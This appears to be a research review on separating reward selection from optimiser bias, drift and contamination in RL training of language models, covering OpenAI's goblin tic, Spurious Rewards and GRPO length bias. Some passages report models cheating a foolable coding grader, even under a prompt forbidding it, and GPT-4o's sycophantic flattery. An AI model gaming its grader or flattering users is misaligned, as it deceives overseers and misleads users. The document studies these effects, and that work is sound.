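If OpenAI published the average gap in reward, others could estimate how large a rise the reward should have produced and compare it with the actual rise. They would also need to know which training run the outputs came from, because the 175% increase was measured in user traffic after a new release, and the audit may have covered a later model.

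### Goblins or playfulness

The Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playful writing. An answer that calls an oven a filthy little goblin probably also has more jokes and a more informal tone than other answers to the same question. If the reward favoured those traits, it would have scored the goblin answers higher on average even if the word itself added nothing to the score, and the word would have spread by hitchhiking on them.

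OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which is a claim of direct selection. That may well be true, but the comparison OpenAI published can't distinguish direct selection from hitchhiking.

A developer could separate the effect of creature words on reward from the effect of playfulness by comparing outputs that are equally playful. A judge could rate each output's playfulness with the creature words blanked out, and the developer could then compare rewards among outputs with the same rating. If the words were left in, the judge might count goblins as part of the playfulness, and the comparison would hide some of their effect on reward. Even with the words blanked out, outputs with the same rating could differ in other ways that weren't rated.

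Editing the outputs avoids that problem. The developer takes an output that contains "goblins", changes only that word, and scores both versions with the same reward, so any difference in score comes from the edit. For example, "filthy little goblins" might become "filthy little boxes". The developer should also add goblins to outputs that lack them, since the word may help only in answers that are already playful. In some outputs, the developer should swap one ordinary noun for another to measure how much the score falls from editing alone.

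Suppose that outputs with goblins score 0.70 on average, other outputs to the same tasks score 0.60, and swapping ordinary nouns in the goblin outputs lowers their score to 0.69. If removing the goblins also lowers the score to 0.69, the word added nothing to the score and the whole gap came from other features. If removing them lowers it to 0.60, the word added about 0.09, nearly all of the gap.

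When an audit replaces a word and compares the rewards, the choice of replacement determines what the test measures. If "filthy little pirates" scores as well as "filthy little goblins" and "filthy little boxes" scores worse, the reward favours whimsical comparisons in general. Goblins would then have spread because the model usually used them in such comparisons. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This suggests that the behaviour that spread was broader than one word, and that penalising "goblin" alone might have led the model to mention raccoons more often.

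How easy the test would be depends on whether people or a model scored the outputs. Mother Jones describes rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say which it used in its own account. A model could easily rescore thousands of edited outputs. Human evaluators could do the same test on a smaller sample, preferably without knowing which outputs were edited.

Rescoring finished text works only when the reward depends on the text itself. It would not work for "Let me double-check", because the maths company's program checks only the final answer.

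### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The rate of goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. We would expect this if training strengthened a general tendency to mention goblins and the prompt added a fixed boost to the log-odds. For example, if the rate rose from 2% to 6% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it, the log-odds would rise by about the same amount in both cases. Training on Nerdy conversations could strengthen the general tendency because the model uses the same weights with and without the prompt.

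But anything that acted on all conversations would also produce equal proportional rises. Another reward might have slightly favoured creature words everywhere, or the model might have learned them from example answers. A control run without the Nerdy reward would help to distinguish these explanations from transfer, because if transfer explains the rise outside Nerdy conversations, that rise should disappear.

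Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far a habit of mentioning goblins spreads beyond the system prompt it was trained under. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt each time, and then measured mentions under other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, where mentions were about 62 percentage points more common than under the others. When it was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread much further. One model, Qwen3-4B, mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under the others.

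Zhao and colleagues propose that this happens because a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that keeps the model close to this persona would change its behaviour everywhere, while training under a more distinctive prompt would have a narrower effect. Across 120 fine-tuned models, covering goblins and three other behaviours, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal activations further from their default state.

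This seems to count against transfer from the Nerdy personality, which is a distinctive prompt. But training history made a large difference. After goblin training under persona prompts alone, the rate under other prompts averaged 0.4%. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the habit without a system prompt, the rate under other prompts was 46%, and further goblin training under the persona prompts raised it to 68%. OpenAI's models already mentioned goblins outside Nerdy conversations, so personality training may have strengthened that existing habit.

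The same researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a grader that the model could fool. After training under a prompt describing an expert programmer, the model cheated in about 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 42% to 55% under three other prompts, including one that forbade cheating. A reward applied under one prompt can therefore affect behaviour under others just as strongly. These experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but they used much smaller models and taught or rewarded the behaviours directly, whereas the Nerdy reward may have favoured goblins only slightly.

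### Inheritance through training data

Developers often use outputs from one model as example answers for the next, which OpenAI says can create a feedback loop. A reward for playful style makes a verbal tic more common, the developers collect outputs that contain the tic, and the next round of supervised fine-tuning teaches it again. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

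Copying alone would preserve a habit but not increase it, because imitation only moves a model towards the rate in its example answers. If the rate rises across releases after the reward is gone, the developers must be assembling the data in a way that favours the habit.

Mixing outputs from different settings into a model's training examples could make a behaviour more common without that model being rewarded for it. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 5% of conversations that use a Nerdy prompt and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Its developers collect example answers to train the next model for ordinary conversations, and 4% of these happen to come from Nerdy conversations, with the prompt removed. About 0.3% of the examples will then mention goblins, so the next model's rate in ordinary conversations could triple without any reward for goblins in its own training. Choosing the liveliest outputs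 as examples could have a similar effect.

*ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (The Decoder) reports that a feedback loop during training spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's evidence for this is weaker than the article suggests, because OpenAI found the words in the training data but did not report how much they contributed. The Nerdy reward may also have been part of GPT-5.5's training, even though that model never launched with the personality, so its further rise may not be purely inherited. It would help to measure how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. If it already mentioned them more often than the finished GPT-5.4, the reward in its own reinforcement learning could not explain that increase.

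Inheritance can also make a control run misleading. Suppose the Nerdy reward raised the goblin rate in GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 learned the habit entirely from GPT-5.4's outputs. Retraining GPT-5.5 with an uninformative reward would leave its goblin rate unchanged, which would show that its own reward had no effect. But neither model would have had the habit without the Nerdy reward in GPT-5.4's training. To detect this, OpenAI would have to retrain GPT-5.4 without that reward, collect new example answers from it, and train GPT-5.5 on those.

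### After the reward was removed

GPT-5.4 Thinking's goblin rate fell in March 2026 because the Nerdy personality was retired, not because training changed. If Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses and contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, replacing them with ordinary responses would alone cut the average rate by about two-thirds.

Removing the reward from training was a more useful intervention, but OpenAI also filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models mention fewer goblins, either change could be the reason. Four training runs, with and without the reward on both the original and the filtered data, would separate the two effects, but OpenAI reports no such runs.

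Measurements of later models would at least show whether the two changes worked together. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on models available up to 1 October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*. They found few comparable measurements of the newest releases and gave no goblin rates for either OpenAI model.

These measurements need prompts that give the behaviour a chance to appear. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post, describes an informal test of five GPT models with short questions, each asked ten times. With no system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times when asked for a creature beginning with G, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The post treats results like these as evidence that the models' habit of using creatures in metaphors did not come from reinforcement learning, because otherwise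 goblins should have appeared. But a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor, and ten samples are too few to detect a rare habit. If 1% of responses mention goblins, ten responses will contain none about 90% of the time.

### The inquiry into GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users so much that many called it unusable. OpenAI reversed the update after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In a retrospective that May, which Wu and colleagues summarise, OpenAI said that its standard evaluations and preference signals had missed the problem.

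If the flattery disappears when a company restores the old weights, the update must have caused it. But an update may combine new data, new rewards and other changes, so reversing it doesn't show which of them was responsible. The goblin audit identified a particular reward, but it lacks the evidence a reversal provides because OpenAI never published what happened when it removed that reward alone.

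Several studies covered by Wu and colleagues suggest how training on people's preferences could produce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's stated view often received higher ratings in preference datasets. This finding has the same limitation as the goblin audit, because agreeable answers may also differ in other ways. In randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 2,405 participants gave higher preference and trust ratings to assistants that validated them. Random assignment rules out the possibility that these assistants scored well only because more generous raters used them.

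Sycophancy can also increase without any reward for agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to adopt a warmer persona, the models' error rates rose by 10–30 percentage points and they affirmed users' false beliefs more often. GPT-4o's flattery could therefore have come from a reward for agreement or from training that made the model generally warmer. To tell which, OpenAI would need to take outputs from the April update's training, remove the unwarranted agreement while keeping the friendly tone, and rescore them with the rewards it used at the time.

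## Experiments that replace the reward

An audit can show that outputs with a behaviour earned more reward, but not whether the behaviour would have risen without that reward. A control run, which repeats the training with only the reward changed, can answer that question. In the best-known experiment of this kind, a maths model became more accurate and wrote more code even when its rewards were random, and researchers still disagree about why.

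### Five rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open maths model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the supposed output itself. Shao and colleagues call this habit code reasoning and detect it by searching answers for the word "python".

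They then trained copies of the model with GRPO, using a different reward for each copy.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 instead of 0 if | Gain in accuracy after 300 steps | Answers with code at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | its final answer is correct | 29.1 points | 47% |
| Majority vote | it matches the model's most common answer from before training | 27.1 points | 72% |
| Incorrect | it matches that most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 points | 86% |
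| Random | a coin flip favours it | 21.4 points | 82% |
| Format | it puts any final answer in a box | 13.8 points | 93% |

The model's accuracy started at 49.4%, and random rewards raised it almost three-quarters as much as the true reward did. Code reasoning became more common under all four substitute rewards, eventually reaching 95.6% under random rewards. Under the true reward, it also rose sharply at first, but by step 150 it had fallen well below its starting level.

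The covariance formula suggests a reason for this reversal. At the start, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28% of those without, so the true reward favoured code. (The paper also gives 29% and 35% for answers without code, but only 28% fits the overall score.) The paper's breakdown of the 500 problems implies that, by step 150, answers without code were correct 82% of the time, compared with 74% for those with code. These figures are only a rough guide to the reward gap during training, because they come from test problems and combine easy and hard ones. If the training gap also changed sign, the true reward would have begun to push code reasoning down.

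Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that much of RLVR's effect on these models is to make them use code reasoning more. This is a fair description of the runs with substitute rewards, but not of the whole true-reward run, where accuracy kept improving while code reasoning declined.

### What the substitutes still reward

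Of the four substitutes, only the random reward carries no information about the outputs. The others can still select a behaviour, so a rise under one of them doesn't show that the behaviour would rise without a signal.

The format reward does not depend on whether an answer is correct, but it may favour code indirectly. Qwen2.5-Math models often get stuck repeating themselves, and may then never produce a boxed answer. Shao and colleagues found that responses with code often avoid this problem, so code reasoning could have spread under the format reward by correlated selection. When they rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the format reward stopped improving accuracy, which suggests that its earlier gains depended on code.

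The incorrect-label reward is also informative. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the solutions that match them contain mostly sound reasoning. An answer must also be readable by the grading program to match any label. This run used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so it differed from the true-reward run in its problems as well as its reward and isn't strictly a control.

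The random reward is a much better control, and its effect didn't depend on a reward probability of 0.5. Shao and colleagues also rewarded answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy eventually rose by 15–20 points each time. At 0.001, with 16 answers per problem, only about one problem in 63 has any rewarded answer, and the rest don't affect the update. Each step used 64 problems, so on average about one per step affected the model. With a probability of zero, every advantage was zero and the model didn't change.

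### How clipping could favour common outputs

Under a random reward, Cov(B, A) is zero on average, so the covariance formula predicts no change in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping caused the rise, which would make the rise a case of optimiser bias. The original version of their paper treated the mechanism as largely unsolved, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

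Each training step sampled 1,024 answers from the model and used them for eight successive updates. With a clipping limit of ε = 0.2, raising a token's probability improves the training objective only until it reaches 1 + ε = 1.2 times its value when the answers were sampled. A token that started at 50% reaches this limit at 60%, a gain of 10 percentage points, while a token that started at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, a gain of 0.2 points.

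Common tokens therefore have more room to rise, but why they would rise on average under random rewards also depends on which updates clipping removes. Without clipping, random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, and the pushes cancel out over time. Clipping removes upward pushes on a token whose probability is already more than 20% above its old value, and downward pushes on one already more than 20% below. The remaining pushes tend to move the token back towards its old probability.

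For a rare token, this can happen in either direction. A token that started at 85% can't rise far enough for clipping to remove its upward pushes, because 1.2 times 85% is more than 100%. It can still fall far enough for clipping to remove its downward pushes, so on balance clipping raises its probability. Over many steps, this should make the model even more likely to write what it already tends to write. As expected, the average probability of the tokens in the model's own answers increased with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

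Code reasoning, at 65%, was common enough that a bias towards common outputs could plausibly have increased it. This bias pushes common behaviours further up, whereas Fabbricatore and Palyulin's mutation-like term pushes rates towards 50%, so the direction of optimiser bias depends on the details of the update rule. A bias towards common outputs is a less natural explanation for the rise in o3's awareness of alignment tests, which started at 2%. It could still contribute if it strengthened a common style of reasoning that sometimes led to remarks about tests.

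Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and they changed the batch sizes in two ways so that the model made only one update from each batch, which leaves nothing to clip. Random rewards raised both code reasoning and accuracy with clipping, but without it neither rose reliably over 650 steps.

This is good evidence that clipping mattered in their set-up, but all three tests have flaws. Changing the batch sizes cut the number of updates to an eighth, so the model may simply have had less opportunity to change in those runs. Switching clipping off avoids that problem, but the results varied widely between seeds, with some runs reaching high accuracy and others getting worse. That variation looks like drift, and measuring an average effect despite it would take many runs.

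### Memorised problems and low baselines

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the gains came from test-set contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after the Qwen model's release, Qwen's figures dropped to zero and 2%.

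Wu and colleagues first confirmed that random rewards raise the Qwen model's score on MATH-500. They then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly damaged performance. In *Spurious Rewards*, too, most of the gains from substitute rewards disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, whose problems were newer than the models. But that test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

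The evidence of contamination is strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that memorisation caused the original gains. Besides being new to the model, long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of task from competition problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other, even in a model that has memorised neither. A closer comparison would use new competition problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH-500.

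*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers inside the model that retrieve memorised answers. To find them, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. This risks assuming the conclusion, because a model can also start answering a question correctly by using code more often, by formatting its answer better or by chance.

A second objection is that the starting score was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the chat template, the standard formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, substantially reduced the untrained model's accuracy, so much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar concern after comparing the scores reported in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised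 results. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 study by Oertell and colleagues attributes the gains to algorithmic heuristics and artefacts of evaluation. In its experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

The untrained model's baseline accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When Shao and colleagues added a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%. This 19.4-point gain, which involved no training, was nearly as large as the gain from random rewards.

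The Latin text also weakens one argument that code reasoning caused the gains. The argument is based on a 15-point rise in accuracy when Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". The irrelevant Latin text raised accuracy by more. To show that the mention of Python caused the rise, they would need to compare that sentence with other opening sentences of similar length.

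These objections are mainly about accuracy, and a rise in code reasoning could be real even if every gain in accuracy came from memorised answers. But contamination could also affect the measured rate of code reasoning. Shao and colleagues found that the model remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. The use of code may therefore depend on the problem being familiar, and its rise on MATH-500 may not carry over to new problems. This could be tested by counting how many answers use code on recent problems at the same checkpoints.

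Contamination can also make a behaviour seem more useful than it is. If the model tends to write code on problems it has seen before and knows the answers to, its answers with code will be correct more often even if the code doesn't help. As with refusals in the OLMo 3 study, comparing answers to the same problem would largely avoid this.

### Whether the clipping bias is large enough

Chen and colleagues accept that random rewards can improve accuracy but reject clipping as the cause. They repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They use a mathematical bound to calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that this correction is too small to provide a useful learning signal.

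The small size of a single clipping correction doesn't rule out clipping as the explanation. Under random rewards, the larger term points in a random direction at each update, so its total grows with the square root of the number of updates. The clipping bias may point the same way each time, in which case its total grows in proportion to the number of updates. If the larger term were exactly 17 times the size of a correction and every correction pointed the same way, the corrections would catch up after 17², or about 300, updates. Shao and colleagues' runs had 300 steps with eight updates each, or 2,400 updates. However, the true ratio may be much higher, and many corrections may cancel out, so this calculation doesn't establish the clipping explanation either.

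Experiments by Chen and colleagues are a more serious challenge. Over several runs with random rewards, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, almost the opposite of what Shao and colleagues reported. The two groups used different training software and prompts, and results without clipping vary so much between seeds that a few runs could easily give conflicting results.

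Chen and colleagues found that clipping has a consistent effect on entropy. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping, so the model's outputs became less varied, and rose without it. They argue that neither change reliably improves accuracy, because concentrating on a model's usual answers can help when those answers are mostly right but can hurt when they are mostly wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on a harder set of problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

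Both groups find that clipping makes a model's outputs more concentrated when the reward carries no information. They disagree mainly over whether this explains the gains in accuracy. Clipping could make an already common behaviour, such as code reasoning, more common even if Chen and colleagues are right that it does not improve the model's maths.

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how many of a model's answers are already correct. They calculate how much advantage the correct answers lose, on average, when a random reward replaces the true one. With 16 answers to a problem, the loss is 4 (before dividing by the standard deviation) if eight are correct, and 1.75 if 14 are. A strong model's correct answers therefore lose less under random rewards, and Chen and colleagues believe this makes the model more likely to improve.

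This helps to explain why strong models have smoother training curves, but not why they improve. The true reward gives the correct answers a total advantage of 4 in the first case and 1.75 in the second, and the random reward removes exactly those amounts. A strong model loses less because it had less to learn from the true reward. But a random reward gives correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is, so something else must raise the strong model's accuracy.

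Their experiments with other models are more informative. Accuracy rose under random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance collapsed. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, although it may be contaminated too. These results show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and suggest that contamination isn't enough to produce it. They don't show that the effect can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues report that both the Llama model's base and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

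Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the question remains open. They note that the studies behind the three explanations (clipping, contamination and model strength) used different prompts, clipping and models. More than one explanation can also be partly true. Clipping could increase a habit that helps the model retrieve memorised answers, and a strong model would have more correct answers to concentrate on.

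### A rise that would have happened anyway

If a behaviour rises just as much under a random reward, the original training signal wasn't necessary for the rise. The signal could still have caused the rise in the original run if another process takes over only when the signal is removed, as a backup generator does when a building loses mains power.

Suppose the maths company finds that "Let me double-check" rises from 10% to 30% under both the true reward and a random one. Under the random reward, the rise must have come from an optimiser bias, or from drift if the company did only one run. Under the true reward, selection may still have caused the same rise, because solutions with the sentence may have received higher rewards and reached 30% before the optimiser bias had much effect.

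Comparing runs throughout training can reveal effects that a comparison at the end would miss. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, code reasoning rose sharply at the start under the true reward but only gradually under the random one. This suggests that the true reward accelerated the early rise, even though the random reward could eventually produce a large rise by itself. By step 150, the random-reward run had far more code reasoning than the true-reward run, so the true reward was by then suppressing the behaviour.

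An audit of the original run would also help, because it would show whether the reward was pushing the rate up, regardless of what happened in the control run. The company could also train with the true reward and no clipping. A rise in that run would suggest that the reward can produce the behaviour without clipping, although the company would have to repeat the run to rule out drift.

The opposite result is easier to interpret. If the behaviour rises in repeated runs with the true reward and stays flat in repeated runs with random rewards, the signal made the difference, but it may not have selected the behaviour directly.

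### Why the effects may not add up

Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points and true rewards raised it by 29.1. The 7.7-point difference can be attributed to the information in the true reward only if the effects of the signal and of everything else in training add together, and there is little reason to expect that they do.

Subtracting one rise from another can understate the effect of selection because rates can't exceed 100%. Suppose a behaviour starts at 65%, and optimiser bias and selection would each add 1.5 to its log-odds. Optimiser bias alone would take the rate to 89%, a rise of 24 points. Both together would take it to 97%, a rise of 32 points. Subtracting the first rise from the second leaves only 8 points for selection, even though it added as much to the log-odds as the bias did.

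A weak signal can also produce nearly the full effect if it has long enough to act. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that makes mistakes at random, rewarding a share of wrong answers and rejecting a share of right ones. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on some of the training questions for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. With the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, J was 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. Correct rewards raised it to 75.9%, so the model still made about 95% of the gain. With the rewards reversed on half of the questions, J was zero and the model learned nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, improved with random rewards, though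 that experiment used a different model and training algorithm.

Researchers learn more by varying the amount of information in the reward in this way than by comparing a true reward with a random one. A behaviour's rate should generally rise more slowly as J falls if selection drives the behaviour, but the speed of the rise should depend much less on J if optimiser bias drives it.

The random reward also changes how much the model updates. Under the true reward, a problem has no effect once all 16 answers to it are correct, so the updates come from fewer problems as the model improves. When a fair coin flip sets each reward, all 16 answers get the same reward only about once in 33,000 times, so almost every problem keeps affecting the model. Clipping and chance may therefore change the model's behaviour more in the control run than they did in the original run, in which case the control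 exaggerates their contribution.

Shuffling the rewards would make a better control. The company would grade each group of answers correctly, then redistribute the rewards at random within the group. A group with 14 correct answers would still have 14 rewards of 1 and two of 0, but regardless of which answers were correct. Groups with uniform rewards would still have no effect. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the advantages realistic while removing the information about individual outputs. The match would become less exact if the two runs diverged in accuracy, because their groups would then contain different numbers of correct answers.

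### Other models and other behaviours

The general-audience summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using substitute rewards as diagnostic controls and testing several model families. Testing several families matters because the existing evidence comes from so few. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, two OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with the true reward, and Llama 3 models mostly gained little from substitute rewards or got worse.

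The effect on code reasoning differed even within the Qwen family. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. The true reward reduced its use of code, as the covariance formula would predict. The majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards also reduced it, but the random and format rewards did not. Averaged over the rewards that changed the model's use of code, 93.9% of the gain in accuracy came from problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language. The comparison with the control rewards suggests that the training signal reduced code use in this model.

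Shao and colleagues attribute these differences to what each model learned in pretraining. A random-reward result is therefore weak evidence about other models, or about other behaviours in the same model. The OLMo 2 models' flat accuracy under random rewards does not show that OLMo 3's evaluation awareness would also have stayed flat. If clipping concentrates a model on its usual outputs, many of its habits could change without its answers becoming more accurate. A control run for evaluation awareness has to measure that behaviour directly, in the model where it rose.

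## Experiments that change the update rule: the case of response length

A control run with a random reward keeps the update rule and removes the information in the reward. Researchers can also keep the reward and change the update rule. The best-studied case is the length of a model's answers.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without supervised fine-tuning. The model's answers grew longer throughout training as its reasoning improved. Many people concluded that the reward had selected longer reasoning, in which the model had learned to check and correct itself. In March, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argued that some of the growth may instead come from a division in GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used.

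### Two divisions in GRPO

GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token contributes −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so the long answer is penalised a tenth as much per token. If both answers are correct and have an advantage of +1, the short one gets ten times as much reinforcement per token. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours brevity in correct answers and length in wrong ones.

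Dividing by length doesn't necessarily make answers longer overall. Suppose a model first decides whether to write a short or a long answer, and half of its answers are correct at either length. The advantages average zero at both lengths, and the average is still zero after dividing by length, so the division has no net effect on the choice.

The division matters when the outcome is settled partway through an answer. Suppose the model has made a mistake that it won't notice, and it can either stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000. The answer is wrong in both cases, so both get the same reward. But after the division, the update pushes down the probability of stopping ten times as hard as the probability of continuing. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, continuing becomes more likely. If the model has already found the right answer, the division makes it more likely to stop.

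GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for each problem, which gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a hard problem where one of eight answers is correct, and 0.5 for an easier one where four are. Suppose a habit is equally common on both problems, and raises the success rate by 5 percentage points on the hard one but lowers it by 6 on the easier one. The habit reduces the average reward, so training would make it rarer if the advantages weren't divided. With the division, the gain becomes 0.15 (0.05/0.33) and the loss 0.12 (0.06/0.5), so training makes the habit more common.

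### Training with the corrected rule

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides each answer's loss by the same constant instead of by the answer's length, and no longer divides by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on questions from the MATH dataset. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

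Under both rules, answers grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. GRPO also inflated length in a Llama model with extra maths pretraining, and Dr. GRPO again reduced the effect.

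Wrong answers became shorter, as we would expect if the division by length had been inflating them. But Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues also don't report how many times they repeated the runs. Repeats would be useful because, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier than GRPO's, which makes drift more likely.

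The finding about accuracy has some independent support. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B model on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. Removing the length bias changed accuracy by less than two points on every test.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) also reports longer wrong answers, in Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while correct answers lengthened only slightly. When training used only correct answers, neither kind changed much in length. The paper attributes the lengthening to the way GRPO spreads the advantage across tokens. Leaving out wrong answers is a less precise test than Dr. GRPO, however, because it also removes everything the model could have learned from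 its mistakes.

### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also checked whether self-reflection had emerged during reinforcement learning, as many people believed. They gave 500 MATH questions to several base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. To detect self-reflection, they combined a search for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" with the judgement of another language model.

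Nearly all the base models already produced answers containing self-reflection. One answer from DeepSeek-V3-Base includes the words "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Model families tended to use different phrases, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' pretraining data.

R1-Zero's base model already showed self-reflection, which it had learned in pretraining, and R1-Zero's training made it more common. "Emergence" is therefore a misleading word for the increase, but the behaviour's presence in the base model doesn't count against selection, since RLVR can reinforce only what a model already writes.

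The increase in length is a more serious problem for the claim that reward selected self-reflection. R1-Zero's answers to these questions were about eight times as long as the base model's. If the chance of self-reflection per character stayed constant, the extra length alone would raise the share of answers containing it from, say, 5% to about 34%. Length stayed roughly constant in one of the o3 tests, but it did not for R1-Zero, so researchers would need to compare R1-Zero's rate of self-reflection per token before and after training.

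Liu and colleagues also tested whether self-reflection was associated with accuracy. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others. This is only weak evidence against selection, because self-reflection may have helped more earlier in training, and it may help a lot on some questions but make little difference on others.

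### Growth that remains

The division by length is unlikely to explain all of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. Between the base model and R1-Zero, the average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although the division should have favoured shorter correct answers.

These figures can be reconciled with the division. R1-Zero solved harder problems than its base model could, and their solutions may need to be longer. Rambling on failed problems could also have spread to solved ones through shared weights. But answers also lengthened under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so the reward probably caused some of the growth.

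The reward can favour length if longer answers are more often correct. *Cliff* (2026) analyses updates in which every token carries its answer's full advantage, and finds that they encourage longer answers only when correct answers are longer than wrong ones. R1-Zero's wrong answers were longer on average, but this may be because harder questions both need longer answers and produce more mistakes, as Liu and colleagues suggest. To tell whether the reward favoured length, researchers would have to compare correct and wrong answers to the same question.

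Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026) trained three small models with several methods of controlling length to test whether long answers help. On most benchmarks, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, for example, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a length penalty scored 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000 tokens.

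On AIME 2025, the hardest of their maths benchmarks, accuracy instead rose with length across the whole range tested for two of the models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. A reward for correct answers could therefore select longer reasoning on hard problems. However, these results compare separately trained models, while GRPO compares one model's answers to the same problem.

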